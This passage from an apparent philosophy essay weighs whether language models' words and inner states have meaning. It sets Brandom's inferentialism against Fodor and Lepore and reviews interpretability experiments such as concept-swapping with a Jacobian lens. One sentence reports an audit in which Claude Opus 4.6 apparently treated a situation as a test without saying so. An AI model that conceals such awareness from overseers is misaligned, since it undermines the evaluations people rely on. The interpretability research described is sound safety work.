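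Grindrod takes one idea from Gareth Evans, who divided the people who use a name into producers and consumers. Producers deal directly with the named person or thing and add to what the community knows about it. Consumers pick up the name and the information from others. Everyone alive today is only a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we can still talk about him. A language model would be a consumer of every name it uses. Evans thought that a consumer must intend to take part in the naming practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement. For ambiguous words, Grindrod borrows Eliot Michaelson's suggestion that what happens later in a conversation can settle what a word referred to. For example, if a chatbot uses the word "bat" and its next sentence is about wings, the word referred to the animal.

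The other theory is Ruth Millikan's. She holds that people keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and that this history gives it its meaning, whatever the person using it is thinking. The ant's trail has the shape of a sentence only by coincidence, so it means nothing. But it is no coincidence when a model prints "bat", because training has made the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people use the word, and those circumstances often involve bats.

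Grindrod's view fits the way we treat models' outputs better than the idea of pretence does. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, is told that bats can, and thinks the answer is about sports equipment. Surely they have misunderstood it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to deny this, because they think there was nothing to misunderstand. They can say only that the reader chose an unhelpful interpretation. On Grindrod's view, the answer is in English and is about animals, even if nobody ever reads it.

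Grindrod gives a good reason to think that a model's words mean something without anyone having to pretend they do, but leaves open whether the model understands them or claims anything by them. A sentence in a phrasebook is also in English and has a meaning even if nobody reads it. Searle could accept all of this, since he never denied that the symbols in his room were Chinese.

### Having something at stake

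John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn", and in his later essays he tried to explain why this matters for meaning. Suppose a scientist's instrument shows something her theory rules out. She has to check the instrument, and if the result persists, she must revise the theory or give it up. Haugeland thought that her claims are about the world partly because she insists on resolving such conflicts and would think less of herself if she didn't. A system that could tolerate any contradiction might store measurements for us, but it wouldn't itself be getting anything right or wrong.

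Haugeland's demand differs from Butlin and Viebahn's condition that losing credibility must be bad for the system, because Haugeland's scientist cares about being right even when nobody would ever find out she was wrong.

Enactivists such as Evan Thompson think meaning begins with life. A bacterium swims towards sugar and will die if it finds none, so sugar is good for it in a way that electricity isn't good for a calculator. Searle also ties intentionality to biology, but he emphasizes what brains are made of and can do, whereas enactivists emphasize that living things have to keep themselves going.

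If Haugeland or the enactivists are right, a system to which nothing matters can't mean anything, however well it reasons. This would exclude language models if they care about nothing. It wouldn't exclude every machine, since somebody might build one that had to maintain itself or that insisted on getting things right.

Cappelen and Dever have a general reply to such arguments, which they call the Game of Lacks. When a critic says that a model can't have some feature because it lacks something necessary for it, they reply either that the thing isn't necessary or that the model has it. To test whether something is necessary, they look at how much people vary. If anyone can think and talk without it, it isn't necessary. This is a good test, and it easily rules out demands for a typical human body or a full set of senses. It works less well against Haugeland, because it is hard to think of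 a speaker who has never cared about anything. Even a bored station announcer who may not care whether the 9.15 is late cares about something.

Their other reply is that models do have things at stake. They say ChatGPT has the goal of answering people's questions, and its "life" goes worse if someone deletes it or trains it on misinformation. In their view, it doesn't matter that training gave it this goal, because parents give children goals too. Nor does it matter if ChatGPT feels nothing when it fails, since a person's life can go worse after their death if one of their projects collapses. The comparison with children is fair, but the one with the dead doesn't help much, because the dead person once cared about the project, and critics deny that ChatGPT has ever cared about anything.

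Cappelen and Dever also have a bolder strategy, which they would use against Searle as well. ChatGPT obviously answers questions, they argue, so if answering questions requires understanding, ChatGPT understands. Similarly, if a detective has Smith's signed confession to a shooting, and someone objects that the killer must have owned a gun and that most people in the area don't own one, the detective should conclude that Smith owned a gun. Cappelen and Dever think billions of conversations with ChatGPT are far better evidence than a few philosophers' reactions to a "weird vignette" about a man in a room.

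But Searle expected those conversations to be convincing. He wrote that we would find it "irresistible" to credit a sufficiently humanlike robot with intentionality as long as we knew nothing more about it. Cappelen and Dever can point out that ChatGPT's users know it is a computer program. Even so, a billion users impressed by the same fluent answers don't provide a billion independent pieces of evidence. And the confession is convincing only because we already know that Smith can confess.

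Describing a brain neuron by neuron reveals neither caring nor understanding. No single neuron cares whether whales are fish, so examining a model's weights one at a time can't show that the model doesn't care. This comparison weakens the enactivists' argument less than it weakens the other arguments, because a neuron is alive. It takes in glucose, repairs itself and can die, and a weight does none of those things. But bacteria do all of them and never claim anything, so enactivists still have to explain how a need to stay alive becomes a concern for getting things right.

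Brandom's view that meaning belongs first to a community may explain why a practice of giving reasons needs members who care about something. People probably wouldn't have started asking one another to justify claims about mushrooms if they hadn't minded being poisoned. But this doesn't show that every member must care. A machine that cared about nothing might still learn to use the word "poisonous" from people who did, although a community made up entirely of such machines would have had no reason to invent the word.

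## What content inside a trained network could be

Neuroscientists explain how a rat finds food in a maze it has learned by saying that certain cells in its brain represent where it is. The rat doesn't make claims or defend them. So if the neuroscientists are right, there is a kind of representation that doesn't depend on speakers, their intentions or a practice of giving reasons, and a trained network might have it too. A single account of representation in people and machines could then start with internal states that carry information about the world and that the rest of the system uses.

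A state can easily carry information, but Baker and colleagues distinguish this from three other properties: the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that other parts of the system could use, and those parts may actually use it. The signals leaving the retina carry useful information about what somebody is looking at, but the brain has to process them heavily before it can use them to recognise an object. A rat's brain might hold a readable record of the texture of the maze walls that has no effect on where the rat goes. Philosophers who explain content by internal states usually require that the system actually use the information and that the state could be wrong.

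### Wrong, or just unusual?

Suppose a pattern of activity in a language model usually occurs when the text is about a spider, but it also occurs during a passage about a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders that spins no web. We could call this a mistake, or just an unusual occurrence of the pattern. We can't decide which by how rare it is, because a rare occurrence can be correct. For example, the pattern might very rarely occur in response to a Welsh riddle, but it would be correct if the answer was "spider".

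Causal theorists hold that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. They have the same trouble with the harvestman as with Joan's fox, because a new cause seems to widen the content to "spider or harvestman". Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that causal theorists also have to choose a point on the chain of causes. A dog produces brain activity through reflected light and an image on the retina, so they have to say why the activity is about the dog and not the light or the image. For a network trained on text, the chain also runs through people who saw spiders and what they wrote. A causal theorist can say that a state is wrong when its cause would not produce it in ideal conditions. But it is hard to say which conditions are ideal for detecting spiders without assuming that the state is there to detect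 spiders.

Teleological theorists defend that assumption by giving the state a function. In Ruth Millikan's and Fred Dretske's versions, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of helping the system respond to. Natural selection supplies the function in animals, which seems to exclude networks. It also excludes Swampman, Donald Davidson's imagined exact duplicate of a man, created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman's brain would work just as the man's does, but none of its states would have a history. Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they would acquire some as he learned from success and failure. Landau and Keren suggest that a network's states could acquire content in a similar way.

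On this account, if training kept the pattern because of what it did when the text was about spiders, the harvestman passage counts as an error and the Welsh riddle as correct. That seems right, but people can disagree about what training kept the pattern for. To predict "eight" after "the number of legs on a spider is", a network only needs to be sensitive to what people usually write there. So the pattern's function may be to track how people write about spiders, in which case repeating a popular mistake would be a success. Later training that rewards correct answers makes it more plausible that the function concerns spiders themselves, at least as far as the people giving the rewards know about spiders.

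Structural theorists look for content in how states relate to one another. A map represents a country because the marks on it are arranged as the towns are, and a set of activations might represent something in the same way. If a network's states for French cities were arranged like the cities themselves, except that Lyon came out north of Paris, the network would misrepresent Lyon's location. However, France and a map of it resemble each other, yet we don't say that France represents the map. A street plan can also happen to fit a second town. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* describes somebody trying to navigate Brussels with a map of Lisbon. That person is misusing a map of Lisbon, not using an inaccurate map of Brussels. Something other than similarity therefore has to determine what a map represents before anyone can identify its errors.

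Landau and Keren use this point to argue against the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Researchers give two networks the same inputs and compare which inputs each network treats as alike. Huh and colleagues found that these patterns of similarity match more closely as networks get bigger and better, even when one network handles images and the other text. They suggested that the networks were converging on the structure of reality. But even if two networks treat the same inputs as alike, that doesn't settle what either network represents. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that bigger networks produce more chance matches. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more modest and local ones remained.

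Ruyant argues that norms of appropriate use determine what a whole language model is a model *of*, in the sense that a street plan is a model of a town. The makers of a language model remove duplicate and poor-quality text from its training data and adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly. Ruyant concludes that the model represents a class of "appropriate" linguistic productions, rather than English or the world directly. On this view, a false sentence about spiders is a misrepresentation only if it is inappropriate by the makers' standards. But Ruyant is discussing the model as something people use to learn or infer things, so a state inside the network might still represent spiders for the rest of the network.

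### Finding a state and changing it

Researchers usually test for such states in two stages. First, they record a network's activations on many inputs and train a small program, called a probe, to use those activations to predict some feature of the input. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it. Second, the researchers change the activations so that the probe would give a different answer, and let the network continue. If the network was using the state, its output should change to fit the new content.

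A well-known early example used the board game Othello, in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, given only as the names of squares. Using probes, they could tell from its activations which squares held which discs. When they changed the activations as if a disc had changed colour, the network began to predict moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler probe was enough if discs were labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. So the network had something like an internal model of the board, but not in the terms the first researchers had looked for.

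Othello has sixty-four squares and a short list of rules. In a language model, an investigator has to find a state that could stand for any of a huge number of things. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a method they call the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to a vector in the middle of the network would, on average, affect the words the model goes on to produce. They compute

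J = E[∂h′ / ∂h]

where h is a token's vector at the chosen layer, h′ is the vector at the final layer for the same token or a later one, and E is an average over many tokens in a thousand passages. The network already has a table for turning final vectors into scores for words. Combining J with that table gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction at the chosen layer. If a vector points strongly in the "spider" direction, it tends across many contexts to make the model say "spider", now or later. The averaging matters because it separates a general readiness to use the word from whatever the vector happens to do in one sentence.

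One of their experiments went as follows:

1. They gave the model the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", so "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer.
2. They read the middle layers with the lens and found "spider" there.
3. They picked "ant" as a replacement. If a vector contains an amount *a* of the spider direction **s** and an amount *b* of the ant direction **t**, they replaced h with h + (*b* − *a*)**s** + (*a* − *b*)**t**. For example, a vector with 5 units of spider and 1 of ant would end up with 1 of spider and 5 of ant. They left everything else in the vector alone.
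4. They let the rest of the network run. Its top answer changed to "6".

The researchers changed a state in the network from standing for "spider" to standing for "ant", without putting in the number of an ant's legs. Later layers then did with "ant" what they had been doing with "spider".

They then repeated this with fifty questions that each had an unspoken middle step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement ranked first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high, since random interference would very rarely produce the right number of legs for the right animal, but many of the replacements still failed.

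Results from Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the network used the animal to work out the answer. Swapping the animals also swapped the answers, and it took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. If the animal swap worked because the spider direction contains a bit of "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

Another check separated the information a network carries from the information it uses. The researchers built probes for middle steps such as "China" without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same thing through different clues. They then split each probe into a part that a few lens directions could express, which accounted for about 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over ninety questions, swapping the lens part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of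 the time, and only 6% when the researchers held the lens part fixed. So most of what a probe could have read about a middle step contributed very little to the answer.

For structural and causal theorists, the ant swap is odd because it puts the network in a state that text about webs doesn't normally produce. Teleological theorists can make the stronger claim that training shaped this state to do a job when the text concerned ants, and that it has now occurred in response to a description of spiders and led to the wrong answer. If that is correct, the researchers have deliberately produced a misrepresentation.

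### One content and many uses

A state that makes the model output "Paris" after "the capital of France is" might only link two pieces of text. We would have better evidence that the state stood for France if changing it also changed the model's answers about the country's language and continent. Gurnee and colleagues changed the state from France to China in the same way for every question, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

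They extended the test to countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each and 192 swaps in total. The predicted answer ranked first in only 76 swaps, or 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and failures were concentrated where the original concept had barely appeared in the lens. Perhaps the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the lens is bad at detecting them. The result supports a fairly general-purpose state for France but is much less informative about *seven*.

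The most interesting experiments for an inferentialist used passages whose language was obvious but never named. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a question about a Spanish passage, it answered that the passage was in French. It also named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and the franc instead of the peseta as the old currency. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

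Line length gave a similar result. A model asked to continue a text with regular line breaks broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers did appear in the lens. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65". The swap also changed the model's answer about the first letter of the number from F to S, but it did not change where the model broke its lines.

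After the swap, the model seems to represent the passage as both Spanish and French, in separate states with different functions. Human perception may divide in a similar way. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mention evidence that a visual illusion can affect what people see and report without always affecting how they move their hands. Brandom would also recognise the contrast between the model's two states. The state that keeps the model writing Spanish is a reliable response to Spanish, which even a device could have, while the state that the model can use to work out the currency, the greeting and the author is much closer to a premise.

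The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that the brain has a "global workspace", where a small amount of information becomes available for report, reasoning and deliberate action. They describe the swaps as an experiment neuroscientists can still only dream of. They also point out differences between the brain and the model. In their theory, the brain's workspace has special neurons with long connections, and ongoing loops of activity sustain its contents. The model has no separate group of units for this, only certain directions in the activity of units that also do everything else. So if the brain and the model can both contain a representative of France, a common account will have to identify it by what it does rather than what it is made of.

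### Which part carries the content?

Researchers disagree about where in a network to look for vehicles. A single artificial neuron may respond to seemingly unrelated things, which led many researchers to study directions in activity or to train a second network to separate the concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what each neuron adds to the output. In the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" a more likely output.

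The example suits a teleological theorist. The neuron represents something like "password tools or Gospels" if we go by its causes, but it has to do with the name "John" if we go by how the later layers use it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is more optimistic still, proposing that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, and that the well-known tangles in older networks had mostly ordinary, fixable causes.

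Others have turned away from trying to explain everything. For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to break models into understandable components and describe how these produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety within about eighteen months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it and need methods that inspect the activations directly more than before. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

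*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inspecting activations by translating them into text. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original. The training does not directly reward descriptions that a person would find sensible or accurate, but the descriptions became more informative as it progressed in all three models tested. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model seemed to treat a situation as a test without saying so.

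But a good reconstruction shows only that the description carries enough information to recover the vector. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which "a worried doctor" stood for something different. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were therefore right to check their findings with independent methods. Translation can't replace intervention, because we still have to see what a state does to find out whether the translator's sentence about it is true.

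### Does the content depend on the investigator?

The philosopher Rosa Cao, one of Baker's co-authors, gives a pragmatist account of what such experiments establish in both brains and networks. On her account, to be a representation is to be something we can repeatedly pick out and manipulate so that it does what we want representations to do in that context. Meeting the first condition makes a state a candidate relative to the probe that picks it out. The second condition rules out drawing a line round an arbitrary collection of activity and calling it "France", because changing that activity must have the effects that changing a representation of France should have.

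Probes improve, so the first condition may seem to make representation depend on the tools we have. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the Jacobian lens that sorts activations into clusters and largely discards those that give poor results. It finds the middle steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original does. A state that shows up only in the new lens surely didn't start to represent something in October 2026, since the network had been using it all along. Cao can agree, because she asks whether we *can* identify a state, and that may have been possible before anyone had done it.

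In *Content Pragmatism Defended*, Coelho Mollo (2017) defends Frances Egan's view, which gives the investigator a larger role, as coherent without arguing that it is true. Egan's favourite example is David Marr's theory of how the visual system detects edges. Cells early in the system compute a mathematical function of the light reaching the retina. If someone connected the same mechanism to a microphone, it would compute the same function of sound. Egan therefore argues that the theory of the mechanism doesn't mention edges. Scientists add edges in an explanatory "gloss" that connects the mathematics to what they wanted to explain, which was how animals see.

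On this view, what a state represents depends partly on what makes an explanation clear and useful. Scientists prefer simple, salient contents and may choose different ones for different purposes. This quickly solves the disjunction problem, because we say that the pattern in the network means "spider" only to avoid the clumsier "spider or harvestman". But an investigator who didn't want to count the harvestman passage as a mistake could gloss the pattern as "spider-like animal", and then there would be no mistake.

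William Bechtel objects that scientists don't treat content as a gloss. Over decades, researchers studying how rats navigate spent much of their effort trying to discover which cells represented places and what exactly they represented. Coelho Mollo answers that a content pragmatist can explain this, because the researchers began with a task, getting through a maze, and naturally described what was going on inside the rat in terms of that task. Coelho Mollo adds that scientists also call things representations out of habit, when "a step in a chain of causes" would do just as well.

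The experiments on language models seem to favour Bechtel. The researchers supposed that a state stood for France, predicted that swapping it for China would change the answers to several unrelated questions, and were often right. They did this when nobody had a finished theory of the network's mathematics to which "France" could be added as a gloss. A gloss can help people make predictions, but we would still need to explain why this one works so well. An obvious explanation is that the network has a state with roughly the role that France has in our reasoning.

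The investigator still contributes something. The Jacobian lens can label a state only with single tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it will miss a concept that takes three words to express, or break it into pieces. Several descriptions may also fit the same swaps equally well. The investigator chooses the questions and the vocabulary, but doesn't determine whether the model then answers "Beijing".

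Coelho Mollo also limits content pragmatism from the start to states below the level of beliefs and desires. If it covered everything, the scientists' own thoughts about edges would have content only because some other theorist found it useful to say so, and that theorist's thoughts would depend on yet another theorist in the same way. A content pragmatist therefore needs a different account of what the scientists themselves mean, and Brandom offers one.

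### How representing could begin

All of these theories explain what a state represents in a system that already has representations. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how a physical system comes to have any. Wu distinguishes three things that people conflate. The first is natural information, which smoke carries about fire because the two occur together. The second is the encoding of statistical regularities, which a network's activations do for its data and smoke does not do. The third, which Wu wants to explain, is a state that is directed at something, that the system uses in a way that depends on what the state is about, and that can misrepresent, where misrepresenting counts as a failure within the system's own organisation and not only to an observer.

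Wu argues that the leading theories can't explain how a system first gets representational states, because at some point each theory uses ideas that apply only to systems that already represent. Dretske, for instance, said that an indicator becomes a representation during a period of learning, when the system acquires the function of responding to what the indicator indicates. Wu thinks this learning already presupposes much of the organisation that Dretske needed to explain. Wu calls this pattern the Representation Regress. Language models make the problem pressing, because they perform so well without having clearly gone through the transition to representing.

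A defender of teleological theories can point out that every step of a language model's training can be described without using the word "about". Training begins with no state to swap and ends with one that, when swapped in, changes the model's answer from eight legs to six. Researchers could test saved copies of the network from different points in training to find out when the swap begins to work. I think Wu would reply that this shows when a very useful statistical encoding appeared, and that the network need not have acquired content.

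It is hard to tell by experiment whether a network's internal state is about a country or only reflects the statistics of text. Swapping France for China changes which country the state is about, if it is about one, but it also changes which statistical patterns the state reflects. People mostly write true things about capitals, so both descriptions predict "Beijing". A better test would use a subject on which most people write something false.

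Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence that bears on Wu's third mark. When a model thought about something it had been told not to think about, the word "damn" appeared in its middle layers. The failure seems to register inside the system. But it was a failure to follow an instruction, and they report nothing comparable when the model went from ant to six in the spider experiment. A user could object that ants don't spin webs, and the model might then correct itself. The error would then come to light in conversation, where Brandom would expect to find it.

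### Picturing and signifying

Sellars thought that we have to distinguish two relations here. In *Being and Being Known* (1960), he imagined a robot that sends out radiation, detects what comes back, and prints "sentences" about its surroundings on a tape. It is also wired to move from some sentences to others, for example from a record of lightning to a prediction of thunder. As the robot moves around and adds to its tape, the tape becomes a better *picture* of the robot's environment. Picturing in this sense relates two arrangements of physical things, and an engineer could study it without knowing what the robot ought to infer.

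If we say that a mark on the tape *signifies* lightning, we mean that it has the role in the robot's system that "lightning" has in our language. We aren't describing a connection between the mark and flashes in the sky, although there may well be one. The same mark can both picture and signify, so it is easy to mistake the two relations for one.

In terms of Sellars's distinction between signifying and picturing, the lens provides evidence about signifying. Gurnee and colleagues label a state "spider" because it tends to produce our word "spider" and because changing it has the right consequences. Whether the network also pictures spiders is a question for the structural theorist, and is harder to answer for a model that has only read about them.

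Huw Price similarly distinguishes two notions of representation, one for states that vary with the environment and one for states that have a role in inference. Leighton adds that something can vary with the environment in two ways. A thermometer does so without human help, but someone has to redraw a map of Pittsburgh when the city builds a new street. Sentences are like the map. On Leighton's minimal account, a sentence is about the world if people are entitled to treat it that way, which requires that they can challenge it, that they withdraw it when it goes wrong, and that observations and failed actions count against it.

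A text-only model's internal states vary automatically with its input text, as a thermometer's reading varies with temperature. But they track facts about spiders only because people observe spiders and correct what they have written about them.

Leighton explains misrepresentation as the defeat of an entitlement, in which a claim turns out wrong and people are no longer entitled to rely on it. This fits the train that doesn't arrive at three better than it fits errors nobody ever discovers. If Ann and Ben had both been wrong about the mushroom and had thrown it away, their claims would have been false but undefeated. Leighton can say that the claims *would* have been defeated if someone had looked properly. But what a proper look would have revealed depends on the mushroom, so the account has to include facts about the mushroom itself.

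The study of inner states competes with Brandom's account only if someone uses inner states to explain what public words mean. The lens doesn't support that use, because its labels come from public words. Otherwise the two can complement each other. Brandom says what a system has to do to reason about France, but very little about how a brain or a network does it. Swapping experiments begin to explain how. They can show that a model reaches its answer through the inner state labelled "spider" and not by some trick, but they don't show that the model is answerable for that answer.

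Investigating a model's inner states and keeping score of its commitments can also lead to different verdicts on the same case. Dehaene and colleagues describe a model that received fabricated search results. Words such as "fake" and "fraud" appeared in its middle layers, although its answer didn't necessarily mention them. An investigator of inner states would say that the model represented the results as fake. A scorekeeper who had just the answer could hold the model only to what the answer contained. This isn't puzzling when a person keeps a suspicion to herself, because what she thinks is a different question from what she has committed herself to in conversation.

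## Whether inferential role fixes content even in people

Most of the doubts so far have been about applying Brandom's account to machines, but Jerry Fodor and the philosopher Ernie Lepore think it fails for people too. They think a word like "dog" probably gets its meaning from some connection, perhaps a causal one, between the word and dogs, and that a language could contain that word and no others. Their alternative has its own difficulties, such as Joan's fox, but those don't show that Brandom's account is right. If inferential role doesn't fix what Ann means by "mushroom", it can't be what she and a machine have in common.

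### One difference of belief

Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, set out an argument that inferential theories lead to holism:

1. An expression's inferential relations at least partly make up its meaning.
2. There is no principled way to separate the relations that make up its meaning from the ones that don't.
3. So all of its inferential relations make up its meaning.

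Suppose Ann thinks tomatoes are fruit and Ben thinks they aren't. She infers from "there's a tomato in the bowl" that there is fruit in the bowl, and he doesn't. On this view they mean different things by "tomato", and the difference spreads to "ketchup", "salad" and every other word with inferential links to it. They can't disagree about whether tomatoes are fruit, because Ben isn't denying what Ann asserts. Ann couldn't change her mind about it either, because she would then mean something else by the word.

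Fodor and Lepore don't accept this conclusion, and they point out that the argument is a slippery slope. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. An inferentialist could say that some inferences matter to meaning and others don't, even if the boundary is vague. The traditional choice for the ones that matter is analytic inferences, which are good because of what the words mean. But this choice is circular, because an inferentialist is trying to explain meaning by inference. W. V. Quine also argued in 1951 that nobody could explain the difference between truths of meaning and truths of fact.

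Brandom thinks Sellars had a better answer, that an inference belongs to a concept if it also holds in counterfactual cases. If the coin in my pocket were copper, it would melt at copper's melting point, so that inference belongs to the concept *copper*. The inference from "in my pocket" to "copper" doesn't belong, even if every coin in my pocket is copper, because a nickel coin wouldn't become copper if I put it there.

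*Brandom Beleaguered* (Fodor and Lepore 2007) gives the counterexample of a train due at six. If the train had been on time, it would have arrived by now, but the timetable isn't part of what "train" means. Fodor and Lepore also object that if laws of nature belong to our concepts, every newly discovered law changes the concepts it is about. Surely the people who discovered the specific gravity of water discovered something about water. Brandom accepts that concepts change with the laws we accept, and doesn't mind if this conflicts with how we ordinarily talk about meaning. Physicists likewise don't have to build a theory around our saying that stone floors are colder than wooden ones.

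In *Making It Explicit*, however, he follows Quine and lets every inference count toward content. He therefore has to explain how Ann and Ben can understand each other at all.

### Moving between perspectives

According to Brandom, the worry depends on thinking of communication as copying an idea from the speaker's head into the listener's. He describes someone who wants to shoot a deer and mistakes a distant horse for one. If you can see that it is a horse, you can use his beliefs to predict that he will aim at it, and your own to predict that he may well shoot a horse. You understand him if you can do both and keep track of whose beliefs you are using. Brandom compares this with Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers, who share one dance although he steps forward while she steps back, unlike soldiers marching in step, who share something only because each does the same thing.

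Fodor and Lepore reply that understanding is just your ability to tell me what you have in mind and my ability to understand what you tell me. That is true, but it describes what needs explaining, whereas Brandom at least tries to say what a listener who understands can do.

Fodor and Lepore's better objection is that before you can use someone's remark in your own reasoning, you have to match their words with yours, and something has to make one match better than another. Brandom suggests that similar inferential roles are enough. He and the physicist Ernest Rutherford disagree about electrons, but they use the same word, both apply it when they see lightning, and both avoid touching bare metal carrying a high current. Fodor and Lepore answer that sharing a sound doesn't help if Rutherford is speaking Latin. They also argue that describing people as "applying" a word or "avoiding" something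 already presupposes content. Someone who says "lightning" during a flash hasn't necessarily applied the word to the flash, and someone who doesn't touch a hot stove isn't necessarily avoiding it.

They are right that nobody has a good measure of similarity of meaning. A listener may not need one, though, because a rough match can be corrected. If Ben takes Ann's "gills" to mean what he calls ridges, he will expect her to agree with things she rejects, and he can then try another match. This explains how people improve their understanding of one another, but it assumes that Ann's responses count as agreeing and rejecting.

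Brandom's other answer is that a concept is a norm that binds the people who use it, whatever is in their heads. Someone who plays a counter in a game makes a move that has consequences even if they don't know all the rules. Similarly, if you call a coin copper, you commit yourself to the claim that it melts at copper's melting point, whether or not you know what that is. Brandom gives the melting point as 1083.4°C, but the modern figure is about 1084.6°C. On his own account, he was still talking about copper even though he was slightly wrong about what he had committed himself to.

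Fodor and Lepore had already objected to this move in their review *Brandom's Burdens* (2001). If you think that being a dog implies being an animal and I don't, we accept different norms, so the appeal to norms only replaces the question of which inferences count with the question of which norms count. Brandom can answer that what follows from "it's a dog" depends on what else is true, not on which norms either of us accepts. But then, Fodor and Lepore say, the inference from lightning to thunder depends on meteorology rather than on any rule of language. If grasping a concept means mastering all such inferences, they argue, "then only God has any concepts."

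A speaker can, however, be subject to a norm she has not mastered, as Ann is when she calls something a chanterelle without knowing about gills. This seems to me a good reply to the charge that holism makes communication impossible, but it changes what "inferential role" means. Ann and Ben's own habits of reasoning do not fix the role they share, because it includes inferences that neither would make and facts that perhaps nobody has discovered.

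### The pet fish

People constantly understand sentences that nobody has said before. The usual explanation is that language is compositional, which means that what a complex expression means depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. So anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Lepore treat compositionality as non-negotiable and argue that inferential roles aren't compositional.

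Part of the inferential role of "pet fish" doesn't come from the roles of "pet" and "fish". From "it's a pet" we can infer that somebody looks after it, and from "it's a fish" that it lives in water. "It's a pet fish" licenses both inferences, but it is also a reason to think that the animal would fit in a tank in somebody's living room. Being a pet is not much of a reason to think so, because many pets are dogs and some are horses. Being a fish isn't either, because many fish are large, such as tuna.

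Fodor and Lepore make the same point about brown cows, using probabilities. Imagine a thousand cows, ten of them brown, where nine of the brown cows are dangerous and no other cows are. Fewer than 1% of cows are dangerous, but 90% of brown cows are. If hardly any brown things are dangerous also, then "brown cow" supports the conclusion that something is probably dangerous, though neither word supports it alone. If the meanings of words combine to give the meaning of a phrase, and inferential roles don't combine in this way, then meanings are not inferential roles.

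*Brandom Beleaguered* uses "pet fish" to make a point about skills. You might be good at recognising pets and good at recognising fish, each under favourable conditions, and still have no idea how to recognise a pet fish, because the conditions that help with one may hinder the other. This is a difficulty for anyone who, like Brandom, explains having a concept as knowing how to do something.

One could reply that the meaning of "pet fish" includes only inferences such as "it's a pet" and "it's a fish", which do come from the parts, and not the inference about the tank. Fodor and Lepore accept these two inferences because the structure of the phrase guarantees them. But an inferentialist also has to include "lives in water" in the meaning of "fish" while excluding other facts about fish, and that requires the analytic inferences that Quine rejected. Fodor and Lepore conclude that three claims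 can't all be true: meaning is inferential role, meaning is compositional, and there is no principled distinction between analytic and other truths.

McCullagh argues in *Do inferential roles compose?* that Brandom can meet even this strict requirement, and that an account of inferential roles based on substitution can explain Fodor and Lepore's examples. Brandom himself concedes that substitution doesn't settle everything. He starts with whole sentences, uses substitution to find their repeated parts, and then uses those parts to interpret new sentences. This settles many of a new sentence's inferences, but not all of them. For example, we can't infer that an apple is red just from its being ripe, or just from its being a Macintosh, but we can from both together. Brandom says that languages are compositional with respect to substitution but not with respect to the remaining inferences, and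 that we may have to investigate the world to learn what follows from a new sentence.

Fodor and Lepore find this baffling. They say we look at apples to find out whether "apples are red" is true, not what it means. They seem right that someone who has never heard of keeping fish at home could understand "pet fish" the first time she heard it. Brandom can say that she understands it well enough at first and better once she has seen a few fish tanks. Following Quine, he thinks there is no principled way to say whether she has then learned more about the phrase or only more about fish.

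### Recursive but not compositional

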